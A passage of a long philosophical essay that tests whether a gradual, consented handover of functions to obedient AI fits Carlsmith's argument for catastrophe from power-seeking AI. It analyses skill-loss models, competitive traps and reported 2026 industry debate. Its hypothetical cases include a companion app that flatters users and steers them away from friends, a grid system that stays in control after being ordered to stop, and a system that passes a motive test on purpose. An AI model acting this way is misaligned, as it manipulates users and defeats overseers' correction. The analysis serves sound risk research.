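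Accepting a role is the ordinary case of delegation, and the least like power-seeking. Even if the system wants the role, wanting more responsibility isn't much of a fault. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe requires agents that would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The delegation thesis doesn't need such agents, because a very large number of modest roles could add up to most of what people now do.

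**Recommending automation.** Suppose the grid company asks its system how to reduce power cuts. The system correctly recommends that it, rather than the engineers, control the switches at night. It may have reached this answer by predicting what it could do with the switches, in which case it chose the plan partly because it would gain power. But it asked openly and for an honest reason, and the company had invited suggestions, so this is closer to a legitimate request for power than to taking power without permission.

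The company could test the system's motives by changing who would get the job. If the system recommends a rival's software or a simple timer just as readily when they would work better, efficiency probably explains its advice. If it recommends automation only when it would be in control, the company should worry. However, a system that recognised the test could pass it on purpose.

A critic could say that the recommendation still shows a problem with the system's objectives. The company presumably wanted fewer power cuts *and* a grid its own staff could run in an emergency, but it only told the system about the power cuts. Carlsmith describes this kind of problem at length. A system that pursues a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for what its designers want, may do well on the proxy and badly on the real aim. On this view, the advice might be misaligned, but it still wouldn't be power-seeking,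 just as neglecting town B during a storm wasn't, so the outcome would remain outside the argument.

**Training for engagement.** A developer trains a companion app to maximise how often people come back. The app learns to agree with users and gently discourage them from asking their friends for advice, because this makes them return more often. Of the five cases, this one is the most likely to bring everyday delegation under premise 4 and the hardest to classify.

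Training may have left the app with a habit of flattery that makes users dependent without the app planning it. If the app instead predicts how much each user will rely on it and chooses replies to increase that reliance, it is making an active effort to gain social influence, which Carlsmith counts as a form of power.

The other conditions depend on what the developer wanted. Carlsmith includes clicks and likes among the simple measures that can fail to capture what designers want. If the developer wanted satisfied users and treated return visits as a sign of satisfaction, the dependence is unintended and comes from a bad objective. If the developer wanted dependent users because they renew their subscriptions, the app is working as intended, and any objection should be to the developer. Under Carlsmith's later definition, an app that behaves as its developer intended is not rogue, even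 if every user would object. Two apps could therefore have the same training and send the same messages, but only one would count towards premise 4 because their developers had different intentions.

Thorstad doubts that mistakes of this kind will become catastrophic. He accepts that they could be serious if developers had to write simple goals, such as maximising the time people spend watching videos, directly into their systems. But current language models understand a good deal about what people mean, so he sees no reason to assume that far more capable systems would need such crude goals. Carlsmith thinks understanding isn't the main difficulty, because a system can know exactly what people want and still pursue something else. Developers may also choose a crude goal because it makes money, and the system's moral understanding may not help if they have trained it to pursue that goal instead.

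This case also doesn't show that premise 4 covers pure delegation, in which every system is stipulated to do what its developer meant. The app fails that stipulation if its developer didn't intend the dependence. If the dependence is intended, the app may fit the stipulation but doesn't count as misaligned.

Staying in control after an order to leave is the clearest example of power-seeking, but the pure delegation case stipulates that this doesn't happen. Carlsmith assumes that designers don't intend their systems to resist shutdown "by appropriate channels", so it matters who gives the order. Suppose a trainee tells the grid system to stop in the middle of a storm, and its instructions are to obey only the control-room manager. Staying on is then what its designers intended. If the manager gives the order and the system stays because staying helps it meet its targets, that is misaligned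 power-seeking.

Carlsmith accepts that some misaligned power-seeking is fairly harmless, such as a police robot that pins down the wrong person but otherwise does as people tell it. A grid system that held on to control of the grid for an extra hour might be similarly harmless. Premise 4 would be true only if such incidents did a great deal of harm in total.

**Foreseeing displacement.** This case depends on footnote 53 of Carlsmith's report, where he counts power-seeking as unintended even if the designers expected it and deployed the system anyway. Gradual disempowerment seems to have the same structure. Suppose the firm that supplies the grid system foresees that in ten years nobody at the company will know how to run the grid. It regrets this but sells the system anyway. Across an economy, many suppliers might foresee the loss of human influence without any of them wanting it.

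But the footnote is about designers who foresee unwanted *power-seeking by the system*, whereas the unwanted change they foresee here is in the company's staff and happens because managers stop hiring engineers. At most, the footnote supports calling that change unintended. It gives no reason to think that the system tried to cause the change or that the system's objectives were at fault.

It is debatable whether the change is even unintended. In the same footnote, Carlsmith points out that AlphaGo's designers did not foresee its every move but did intend it to play well. Similarly, a company that buys software to replace its staff may not have foreseen each job the software would replace, but it did intend to replace staff. Even if the change counts as unintended, this case would not come under premise 4, because two other conditions would still be unmet.

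### Damage that looks like growth

Premise 4 also requires high impact, which Carlsmith suggests defining as more than $1 trillion of damage from all the systems together. For comparison, he cites estimates of about $770 billion for the Chernobyl disaster and $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States. An engagement app with 100 million users would reach the threshold if it caused an average of $10,000 of harm per user.

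The threshold works well for insurable losses, such as stolen money and wrecked power stations, but badly for a handover that makes the economy more productive. For example, a country might produce $10 trillion of goods and services a year, of which $6 trillion goes to workers as wages. If companies then replaced most of the workers with AI, output might rise to $13 trillion while wages fell to $2 trillion, and owners would receive $11 trillion instead of $4 trillion. Workers would be $4 trillion a year worse off, but anyone who looked only at total output would see a gain of $3 trillion.

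One could ignore the gains and count only the workers' losses, which pass the threshold within a few months. That would make the threshold far too easy to meet, because many useful inventions have put people out of work. It would also miss a version of the story where the government taxes the owners and gives workers back the whole $4 trillion, so that nobody loses any income but the workers still lose their bargaining power.

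A better reply is that losing influence is itself a kind of damage, even though it doesn't appear in economic statistics. If each of the world's roughly 8 billion people would want at least $125 for permanently giving up all say in how their society works, the total loss would be at least $1 trillion. Most people would presumably want much more. This seems a fair reading of Carlsmith, who offered the $1 trillion figure only as an illustration and didn't say that damage had to show up in measured output.

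Counting lost influence as damage in this way would let a peaceful handover meet the threshold, but the threshold would lose much of its role in the argument. Part of Carlsmith's hope about premise 5 was that people who had suffered $1 trillion of damage might act before things got worse. If the damage is lost influence, people may reach the threshold without noticing, and by then they may be less able to act.

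It would also weaken one of his reasons for doubting premise 4, that companies and governments have strong incentives to avoid failures costing trillions. In a handover that raises output, companies make money and the government collects more tax, so both have an incentive to continue.

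## Premise 5: whether people could take delegated functions back

Companies and governments that gain from handing functions to AI could still change their minds, and in the pure delegation case no AI system would resist. This is the best reason for leaving delegation out of the six-premise argument. Premise 5 is that power-seeking will scale up until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity. Carlsmith thought people should be able to notice and correct a problem in a system that doesn't resist them.

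This premise treats the AI system as the main obstacle to correction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* mentions three things that may allow people to take delegated functions back: effective rights to decide, something to replace the system with, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. An obedient system secures only the right to decide, and perhaps only formally. If a grid company orders such a system to stop running the grid, the system will comply, but the company will still need engineers who can do the work.

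### Lost skills

Doctors who get used to AI help during colonoscopies may become worse without it. Budzyń and colleagues found in 2025 that experienced doctors working without AI detected adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4 per cent afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes other researchers' objections. The study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect the detection rate, and detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had lost skill.

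If delegating work to AI does erode people's skills, those who once had the skills can probably recover them. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, says that bringing back the practice AI displaced is in principle a simple remedy. But a company that stopped training engineers 20 years ago has nobody who can resume practising, and *AI Debris* (2026) warns that removing an AI system does not restore the staff, their unwritten knowledge or confidence in human judgement.

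Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, go further and argue that a society can lose its skills almost irreversibly. Their model tracks human skill *H* and the share of tasks that people delegate *D*, each between 0 and 1:

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

The first term is learning, at a speed set by α, and the second is forgetting, at a speed set by β. People learn only on tasks they still do. Those who know nothing start very slowly, but ε, set at 0.01, lets them learn a little even from zero. In simulations, skill settles above 0.8 as long as AI has less than 80 per cent of expert human ability, but falls to 0.16 when AI reaches 90 per cent. Park and colleagues say that recovery from complete dependence would take on the order of 1/(αε), or 100/α.

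The paper's own equation supports a more hopeful estimate. If people stop delegating altogether, *D* is 0 and the forgetting term disappears. Skill then climbs from nothing to half its maximum in about 4.6/α, and to 90 per cent in about 6.7/α. The figure of 100/α assumes that learning continues at its slow initial rate, but learning speeds up as skill returns. With α at 1 per year, which would suit a trade that takes about seven years to learn, people would be back at 90 per cent in about seven years, rather than the century that 100/α implies.

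Park and colleagues fitted a much lower learning rate, an α of 0.013, to the mathematics scores of 15 countries. If that is a yearly rate, getting back to half would take about 350 years. But that can't be how fast people learn from a competent teacher, because children everywhere start with no mathematics and learn a good deal of it within ten years.

People stay dependent in the model because of a second equation, in which delegation keeps rising for as long as AI does the work better than they do. A society that had lost its skills could regain them, but it would have to accept years of worse work, and at every moment delegating would look like the better choice. The model therefore supports the claim that the loss is permanent only if nobody is ever willing to accept those years. Preventing the loss looks easier than reversing it, since people in the simulations who had to do 20 per cent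 of tasks without AI kept 92 per cent more skill than in the baseline.

In the pure delegation case, the AI system could also be a very good teacher of the skills people had lost. Medieval builders who wanted to make Roman concrete had no such teacher. An obedient system that can run a power grid can also write the textbooks, simulate storms for trainees, and hand over one substation at a time. Relearning the skills would take years, perhaps decades, but losing them doesn't make the loss of influence permanent.

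### Dependence on automated supply

People handed the running of farms, ports and power stations over to AI systems one function at a time. They could take these functions back the same way, keeping each AI system running until its human replacements were ready. They would not have to switch off every system at once, which would kill a lot of people.

A hostile system would be far harder to remove than an obedient one, which would delete any copies of itself on request. Carlsmith imagines a misaligned system with so many back-up copies that destroying them all would mean shutting down the internet, and he accepts that people might be unwilling to do that. So on his account, correction can fail because it would be too disruptive. Ordinary dependence on an obedient system can also make correction disruptive, without any system planning it.

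Some dependence is permanent. About half of the world's population eats food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, and nobody could abolish it now without mass starvation. But people still decide how much to make and where to spread it. Similarly, they would need to take back only the decisions from AI, and deciding takes fewer people than doing the work. The grid company might leave the switching to its AI system for ever but train 50 engineers who understand it well enough to overrule it.

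That would fail if AI ran the grid in ways no engineer could learn in a lifetime. The company could then tell the system to use simpler methods that people can follow, which would mean accepting more power cuts. Dependence on supply is therefore another drawback, and possibly a very large one.

### Competitors who carry on

Training engineers takes a fixed number of years, but even after that, a company that brings its engineers back still has to compete with rivals that haven't. Carlsmith discusses a similar problem, the "alignment tax", which is the money or capability a developer gives up to make a system safe. Without strong coordination, this tax puts cautious developers at a disadvantage.

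*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) points out that a worker who does a job less well than AI lowers output for as long as the firm keeps them engaged in it, even though the practice builds skill. Unlike the alignment tax, which research might reduce, this tax on human involvement grows every time AI improves.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes a "reversibility threshold" past which rebuilding human capacity would take so much investment for so long that institutions would rationally decline to do it. The paper itself raises the open questions of where the threshold lies and whether real institutions have one. Institutions past the threshold would also be unwilling to rebuild rather than unable, and people have sometimes made very expensive choices for political reasons.

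A company that goes back to human decision-making while its competitors stay automated may go bankrupt, but a country that does the same would usually survive. Suppose two countries have economies of the same size. One goes back to human decision-making and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the other stays automated and grows by 7 per cent. After 50 years the first economy is about an eleventh the size of the second, but it has still grown to 2.7 times its original size. Canada's economy is an even smaller fraction of the size of the United States economy, and Canadians still govern themselves.

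Canada is also an ally of the United States. A country facing a hostile neighbour with 11 times its resources and an automated army might lose its human government, and fear of this could stop it from ever taking delegated functions back. Military rivalry is therefore the form of competition most likely to make delegation permanent. Even then, delegation would be permanent only if the rivals could not agree to reverse it together.

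### People who profit

Even if an AI system doesn't resist correction, its owner may. The lobbying assistant described under premise 3 would shut down if its employers asked, but until they do, it will lawfully and skillfully oppose every bill that threatens them. Carlsmith's reasoning that unresisting systems are easy to correct therefore holds only if the people who instruct those systems are also willing to have them corrected.

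Jedlička expects some people to be unwilling to take delegated functions back. He imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of AI entrepreneurs and everyone whose living depends on the industry, such as staff at AI companies, service firms and infrastructure providers. It would have money, political influence and a shared interest in expanding the industry.

Vested interests usually delay reform rather than prevent it permanently. British slave owners held off abolition for decades, until Parliament voted £20 million in 1833 to compensate them. The people who benefit from delegation could make it permanent only if nobody could ever outvote, tax or compensate them. Human influence would then be concentrated in a few people rather than ended, which is a rival explanation of the danger.

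### Weaker means of acting together

People need collective action to overcome all these obstacles, whether by paying to train engineers, reaching agreements with rival countries or outvoting those who profit. Losing the ability to act collectively would therefore be worse than losing any one skill. Kulveit and colleagues think AI will give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which could make it harder for citizens to coordinate.

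Citizens might also have only "hobbled civilian versions" of the AI their governments use, as Duvenaud put it to 80,000 Hours. An automated army would make coups easier, since a handful of people with the administrator passwords wouldn't have to convince any commanders or soldiers. Wiblin called this "a bit of a one-way gate", because people couldn't fight the machines to undo it.

This obstacle is arguably the most likely to be permanent, but it involves a person seizing power, so it falls outside the pure delegation case. In the pure case, the army obeys the legal authorities, and no one would use force against a parliament that voted to take functions back. People would still have to want this and agree on how to do it, and their rivals would have to do the same at about the same time.

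Duvenaud sees a race between better global coordination and the loss of human influence. People have a lot of influence now but coordinate badly across the world, and they may later become much better at it. Wiblin suggested, for example, that rival powers could jointly build an AI system that enforces their agreements and that each of them can inspect. If better coordination arrives while people still have influence, they can stop competing over who delegates fastest. If it arrives afterwards, automated institutions might make the agreement among themselves and enforce it indefinitely. Delegation could then become permanent without a coup or any system disobeying. This route to permanent delegation is speculative, but more convincing than lost skills.

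### Warnings and correction

Carlsmith's hope for correction rests partly on what he calls warning shots. Weak systems with bad objectives are likely to misbehave in ways people can catch, such as lying or trying to get resources they shouldn't have, which would alert everybody before stronger systems arrived. Delegation may give no such warning, because each step looks like a success. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes this point about armies, where small losses of control might go undetected until people have given up their authority.

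He did not think that warnings would be enough even for power-seeking AI, because people can recognise a problem without solving it, more capable systems will be better at hiding, and some people will continue anyway for profit or advantage. The second reason doesn't apply to pure delegation, since obedient systems don't hide anything, but the other two apply in full.

He used climate change as a sobering comparison. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s. More than 30 years later, the problem was still getting worse. He noted that the harm from misaligned AI might be more immediate, more direct and easier to trace to its source. A slow handover of functions has none of these features, so climate change is more like delegation than like the danger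 he was writing about. It comes from millions of people doing things that benefit them, not from an adversary trying to heat the planet.

In other cases people did hold back. Carlsmith mentions nuclear power, which countries such as the United States cut back after accidents, and human cloning, which people avoid mainly for ethical reasons. Cloning is the more useful precedent because people rejected it without needing a disaster first. But a country gains very little by cloning people and could gain a great deal by automating its economy.

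Kulveit and colleagues have a deeper reason for pessimism, which is that people who delegate the work of government and the press hand over some of the means they would use to correct the mistake, and the trouble in one domain spreads to the others. After a reactor meltdown, by contrast, the voters, journalists and regulators who respond are separate from the reactor. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* adds that formal channels for complaint could make the problem worse. If citizens can object to an automated decision and see that an auditor has looked at it, officials may feel entitled to delegate more, whether or not the objection changed anything.

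How much delegation weakens people's ability to take functions back depends on how far it has gone. In the early stages, voters, journalists and regulators still have their full powers, and they can get help from the same AI that later weakens them. Carlsmith expected people to have much better tools for detecting and constraining bad AI behaviour by the time those tools were needed. The claim that delegation subverts correction is plausible for a society that has already delegated a great deal, but it doesn't explain why people would do nothing in the first ten years.

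### Resistance and reversal

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in a 2026 critique that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, model only feedback that makes things worse. The societies they describe slide towards catastrophe with almost no opposition, which he finds implausible because disruptive technology has so often provoked revolt. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rural labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. People whose jobs AI threatens today are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

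He also doubts that delegation would proceed the same way everywhere. The European Union has strong traditions of workers' rights and social security, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, and the United States regulates AI lightly. Some of these places might slow or reverse delegation while others continue. Fear of advanced AI could also set off a backlash large enough to redirect the technology before it arrives, an event he calls a "social singularity". In that case, the 2025 thesis might help prevent the disempowerment it predicts.

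The natural reply is that whoever gives in to the protesters will fall behind competitors. This is a good answer when one company or one small country gives in, but a weaker one for a bloc the size of the European Union, which could fall far behind and still run its own affairs. Resistance can also change the terms of competition. Jedlička cites the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. The agreement they won covered all the major studios, so none could undercut the others by ignoring it.

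But the writers won because the studios needed their scripts. Kulveit and colleagues therefore answer Jedlička better with their claim about labour than with their claim about competition. Once nobody needs people's work, they gain no leverage by withdrawing it. Jedlička's own examples support this, since he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The examples show that people will probably resist, but not that they will win.

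He also concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades or fix a society's path permanently, and that control over a much more intelligent AI could still be lost for good. He allows that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest breaks out. So his critique counts strongly against a smooth slide into disempowerment, but much less against permanent disempowerment.

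Conflict would also mean that this was no longer a case of pure delegation. If crowds try to take functions back and an automated police force stops them, people are no longer approving each step, and somebody presumably gave the police their orders. To the extent that Jedlička is right about resistance, people are less likely to lose their influence through delegation alone. If they lose it at all, it is more likely to be because some people use AI against others.

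### Many systems and no misalignment

In a passage on "multipolar" scenarios, where many systems have similar capabilities, Carlsmith says what matters is "whether *humans* have been left out". He compares people's position to that of chimpanzees today, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single person or institution runs it.

He then says the human position would seem to him "tenuous" if nearly all of the most capable systems were seeking power in misaligned ways and these systems drove and controlled most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth. Without the misalignment, only the second condition is left, and it is very close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

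How much danger remains depends on whether people control the growth that AI systems drive. Obedient systems could do all the research and run all the factories while people kept the right to redirect them. Chimps never had that right over humans, so the comparison with them loses much of its force. But Carlsmith observes in a footnote that human abilities constrain today's corporations, and human values guide them, in ways that would not apply to fully non-human corporations. Delegation removes the constraint of human abilities even if every system is aligned, and human values then guide the work only if somebody still gives instructions that reflect them.

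People's position in such a world could still fairly be called "tenuous". To have any effect on its direction, they would have to act together, at great expense and against their short-term interests. Their disempowerment would be permanent only if rivalry between states, or an agreement made without people's involvement, held indefinitely. Even then, premise 5 would be false as written, because it requires "some of this power-seeking" to cause the disempowerment, and the pure delegation case involves no power-seeking.

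### If a few owners keep control

Suppose everyone loses their influence except 1,000 people who own the automated companies. They are one person in 8 million, so by a simple count "nearly all of humanity", in Carlsmith's wording, has lost its power. But Carlsmith was writing about people losing power to AI systems, and here they have lost it to other people who use AI systems. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats competitive pressure as a contributor to both dangers, and the same handover could lead to either.

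The difference matters a good deal for reversibility. A thousand owners could meet and agree to slow down together, which 8 billion people can't do, and their systems would carry out the agreement. Everyone else would depend on the owners' goodwill, but the owners could still undo the loss.

The owners may turn out to have less power than they seem to. Duvenaud compares them to English kings, who once owned everything and became figureheads, and to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats had land and political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth.

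The comparison with kings is imperfect because kings lost their power to parliaments and ministers who wanted it and refused to obey when it mattered, whereas the owners' AI systems would obey. If an owner told one company to bring people back, it would do so but lose money. Owners are therefore much less helpless than a figurehead king, unless they all face the same problem as the two rival countries and none of them dares to go first.

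## Premise 6: whether a loss of influence that people agreed to is a catastrophe

If no owner or government dares to be the first to take functions back from AI systems, human influence could end even though people agreed to every step. Premise 6 is that humanity's disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which means roughly that it would drastically reduce the value of the futures open to civilisation. Carlsmith gave this premise his highest probability, 95 per cent, though he said he hadn't thought about it very much. The figure assumes that the first five premises hold, so it applies to a world in which misaligned AI systems have taken power, and a world in which people gave the power away needs a separate assessment.

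### Unintentional and imposed

Carlsmith wants to avoid disempowerment that is "imposed" on people by AI systems they have lost control of, and he also describes the loss he fears as "unintentional". He thinks sharing power with AI may turn out to be right, especially if the systems are conscious and cooperative, and that some of them might have a just claim to political rights. But he wants humanity to choose that path knowing what it is doing and why.

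If rogue systems took over, the loss of power would be both unintentional and imposed. In the pure delegation case, it would probably be unintentional but not imposed, since no AI system imposes anything. A hospital board that approves automated surgery intends to make operations safer, and a parliament that approves an automated tax office intends to save money. Thousands of such decisions could end human influence without anybody intending it.

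Carlsmith's reason for caring about control suggests that people's lack of intention to give up power matters more than their agreement to each step. He worries that humans will lose control before they are mature enough to understand the possible futures and choose wisely among them. This worry doesn't depend on humans having a deep right to power over AI systems. A society that drifts out of power without ever considering the question has missed the chance to choose as completely as one that AI systems overthrew. So his concern extends to delegation, unless approving each step amounts to really choosing the result.

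### Agreeing to each step

Suppose three voters decide whether to hand the tax office, the courts and the army over to AI. Each is happy to hand over two of them, provided people keep the third.

| | Tax office | Courts | Army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carla | Yes | No | Yes |

Every proposal passes by two votes to one, and AI ends up running all three institutions, even though all three voters oppose that outcome.

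The result depends on the voters treating each proposal separately. If the army comes last, Ben might notice that people have already lost control of the tax office and the courts, and decide that people should at least keep the army. A parliament that reviewed all the handovers together every year could also catch the problem. In practice, though, many bodies make these decisions, and a hospital board has no reason to ask what the army is doing.

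People also need to understand what they are agreeing to. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) uses game theory to study when people check an AI system's work. Checking takes effort, so it can be sensible for each person to skip it. If most people do, the standards by which a society tells good information from bad get worse, and everybody is worse off. This decline would make it harder for a society to make the informed choice that Carlsmith has in mind, and it would result from the same kind of small, reasonable decisions.

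### Choosing under competition

Even perfect knowledge may not be enough to prevent harm. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace their workers even though they can all see that this will ruin their own customers. The numbers below fit the simplest version of the model.

Suppose ten firms each employ 100 people at $50,000 a year, and AI can do each job for $20,000. Each worker spends $40,000 a year on the ten firms' products, split equally among them, and workers who lose their jobs find no other income. A firm that replaces one worker saves $30,000. The ten firms together lose $40,000 in sales, but the firm that replaced the worker loses only $4,000 of that. It gains $26,000 overall, while the other nine lose $36,000 between them.

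The table shows how one firm's yearly profit changes if firms replace either all their workers or none:

| | The other nine keep their workers | The other nine replace them |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its workers | No change | Down $3.6 million |
| This firm replaces them | Up $2.6 million | Down $1 million |

Each firm is $2.6 million better off if it replaces its workers, whatever the other firms do. So all ten replace them, and each ends up $1 million worse off than if none had. The 1,000 workers also lose their jobs.

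Every owner in this example acts willingly and knows exactly what will happen. A promise to hold back wouldn't help, because each firm would gain by breaking it. This makes the problem harder than agreeing on which side of the road to drive, where nobody gains by ignoring the agreement.

If the government taxed firms $36,000 for each worker they replaced, a firm would lose $10,000 on each replacement and would keep its staff. All ten owners should vote for this tax because it would save each of them $1 million a year, even though each would choose to replace workers without it. When people would vote for a rule to stop themselves from doing something, their doing it is poor evidence that they want the result.

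Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on profits or a universal basic income would not have the same effect. Either could make people more comfortable without changing what a firm gains by replacing one more worker, so automation would continue at the same rate. This could lead to relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less influence.

The trap depends on the model's assumptions. If workers who lost their jobs moved into better-paid ones, each replacement would increase total sales, and firms would automate too little. The model also assumes that firms decide only once, whereas real competitors deal with one another for years. Hila points to Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs played the same kind of game repeatedly and those that cooperated with cooperators did well. Ten firms might manage to cooperate this way, but it would be much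 harder for the millions of firms in an economy.

The model is also about profits rather than influence, though lost influence could work the same way. Suppose each of a million owners would pay $1 million to preserve human influence over society, and each can earn an extra $100,000 by delegating. If one owner's delegation removes a millionth of that influence, it costs that owner only $1, so they all delegate, and each ends up $900,000 worse off by their own reckoning. Owners who don't value human influence, or who would prefer AI to be in charge, would be getting what they want.

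### The dispute of November 2026

Some people want AI to be in charge of more. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters of this view argue that once AI is demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less if the cars prove safer than human drivers.

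Mills also cited remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, including a February interview in which he said that people would want to hand life-critical cases over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

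Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026, Newsweek). He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and said that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its report. Earlier that month, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", so the two men agree on this point.

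Amodei opposes AI governing society, but thinks having AI do a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, is clearly desirable in many cases. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. His distinction is reasonable for any single decision, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that enough tasks can add up to control of society. The lobbying, tax and newspaper assistants described under premise 3 did only their tasks. Opposing government by AI therefore doesn't settle how many tasks people can safely hand over. Amodei partly recognises this, since he thinks it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, for example where they would cause severe job losses.

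Many people who expect a handover don't seem to be choosing it. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. He said that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a big AI company who said that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other option once superintelligence arrived.

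Resignation of this kind isn't consent. It may also help bring about the handover, because people who think it is inevitable have little reason to accept the disadvantages of holding back. Ball, who says he despises the consensus, argues that its adherents have been wrong about the pace. He thinks that five or ten years ago they would have expected AI as capable as today's to have caused much more unemployment and disempowerment than it has. But he concedes that he could be wrong, particularly if autonomous AI companies start to beat human competitors.

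The dispute is weak evidence about how many people want a handover, because it rests partly on anonymous sources and the executives who took part sell competing products. But it does show that senior people in the industry now treat a willing handover as a practical question. OpenAI's 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Carlsmith wanted humanity to make such a choice deliberately, and arguing about it openly is a better start than not discussing it, though most of the people arguing so far work for AI companies.

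### Later generations

Even if everyone alive voted for a permanent handover with full knowledge, it would also bind people not yet born, who had no vote. Thomas Jefferson raised this problem in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He argued that the earth belongs to the living, and that every law should therefore lapse after 19 years, his estimate of how long a generation lasts. Madison replied that later generations inherit benefits as well as burdens, and that people who leave an old law in place can be presumed to accept it.

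Madison's answer works well for ordinary laws, because people can repeal them. It fails for a permanent handover, because people who can't end an arrangement don't show that they accept it by leaving it in place. People born afterwards would have the loss of influence imposed on them, though by their ancestors rather than by the AI systems.

A decision to keep control also affects later generations, who might be poorer or die younger because their ancestors refused to hand it to AI. But those generations could still reverse the decision. Waiting would most harm people alive now, some of whom might die of diseases that an AI-run health service could have cured. This is a good argument for letting AI run the health service, but it is no reason to make the arrangement irreversible.

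Later generations might be happy with what they inherited, just as the newspaper's subscribers under premise 3 might end up with no regrets. Hila discusses "reverse adaptation", the political theorist Langdon Winner's term for people adjusting their goals to fit the technology they have. Such contentment would not show that the original choice was good, but it would still matter somewhat, since contented people are better off than miserable ones.

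### Prosperity without influence

An outcome that nobody properly chose need not be a catastrophe. Nobody chose the English language or the layout of London, and people live well enough with both. Kulveit and colleagues argue that relative disempowerment would be far worse, even if living standards never fell. People would lose the ability to direct economic resources towards ends they had chosen, which the paper calls "an enormous loss of human potential". Almost all economic activity might eventually serve AI operations, for example by building vast computing facilities for calculations that no human understands or needs.

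The size of the loss depends on how much the economy grows. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy. If the economy grew a hundredfold while people's spending only doubled, they would be twice as rich as now but would receive 1.4 per cent of what it produced. This is a clear improvement on the present, but it might be a disaster compared with what people could have done with the other 98.6 per cent. The definition of existential catastrophe concerns the futures people could have had.

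But how good the future is may matter more than who steers it. If the other 98.6 per cent went to something worthwhile, such as huge numbers of AI minds living happy lives, the future might be better than any that people would have created. The definition allows for this, because Ord counts any new kinds of moral agents that people create as part of "humanity". Carlsmith lists several reasons for optimism about a future run by AI systems. The systems might be conscious and happy, or they might share some human values. Intelligent beings might also converge on similar goals as they understand more, perhaps because those goals are objectively right. Carlsmith doubts this last reason, because an AI system programmed to lose at chess will not come to see that it ought to win as it gets smarter.

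Optimism about AI systems' own values is of little use in the pure delegation case, because obedient systems would keep following the instructions people had left them rather than act on values of their own. If those instructions were to increase each company's earnings, the systems might fill the world with very profitable factories, and whether those factories contained anything of value would be a matter of luck.

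People could leave better instructions, for example that the whole surplus must go towards good lives for humans and any other beings that matter. If they got the instructions right, the future could go very well with nobody steering it. But they would have to get them right the first time. If Europeans had permanently fixed their values in 1700, the result would have included slavery. People who keep their influence can correct mistakes that they don't yet know they are making. This is the strongest reason to care who steers the future, and it doesn't require believing that human control is valuable in itself.

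### Futures open in name only

The pure delegation case also exposes an ambiguity in the definition of existential catastrophe. In a footnote, Carlsmith notes that Ord deliberately didn't say how to measure the value of humanity's potential. One simple way is to measure it by the best future still open. But a totalitarian regime could always free its people if it wanted to, so very good futures remain "open" to it even if it will almost certainly never choose them. Carlsmith says that jumping out of a window is open to him in the same sense.

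The problem is sharper for delegation than for a takeover because obedient systems would help people restore human control, whereas rogue systems would resist. Even if rivalry between countries means that people will never order the systems to help, a good future run by people is still open to them in the regime's sense.

The alternative is to take probability into account. Suppose the best future is worth 100 and has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and that otherwise the future will be worth 10. The expected value is 55. If a handover then cuts the chance of the best future to 1 per cent, the expected value falls by about four-fifths, to 10.9. On the simple measure nothing has been lost, because the best future still possible is worth 100.

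Carlsmith points out that expected value has problems too. For example, learning that the universe is much smaller than people thought could count as an existential catastrophe, even though only people's knowledge had changed. He leaves the question unresolved. Expected value still seems the better measure for judging delegation, because the simple measure would also exclude a dictatorship that lasted forever, as long as the dictator was free to resign.

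## The reply that the serious cases need misaligned AI or a human power grab

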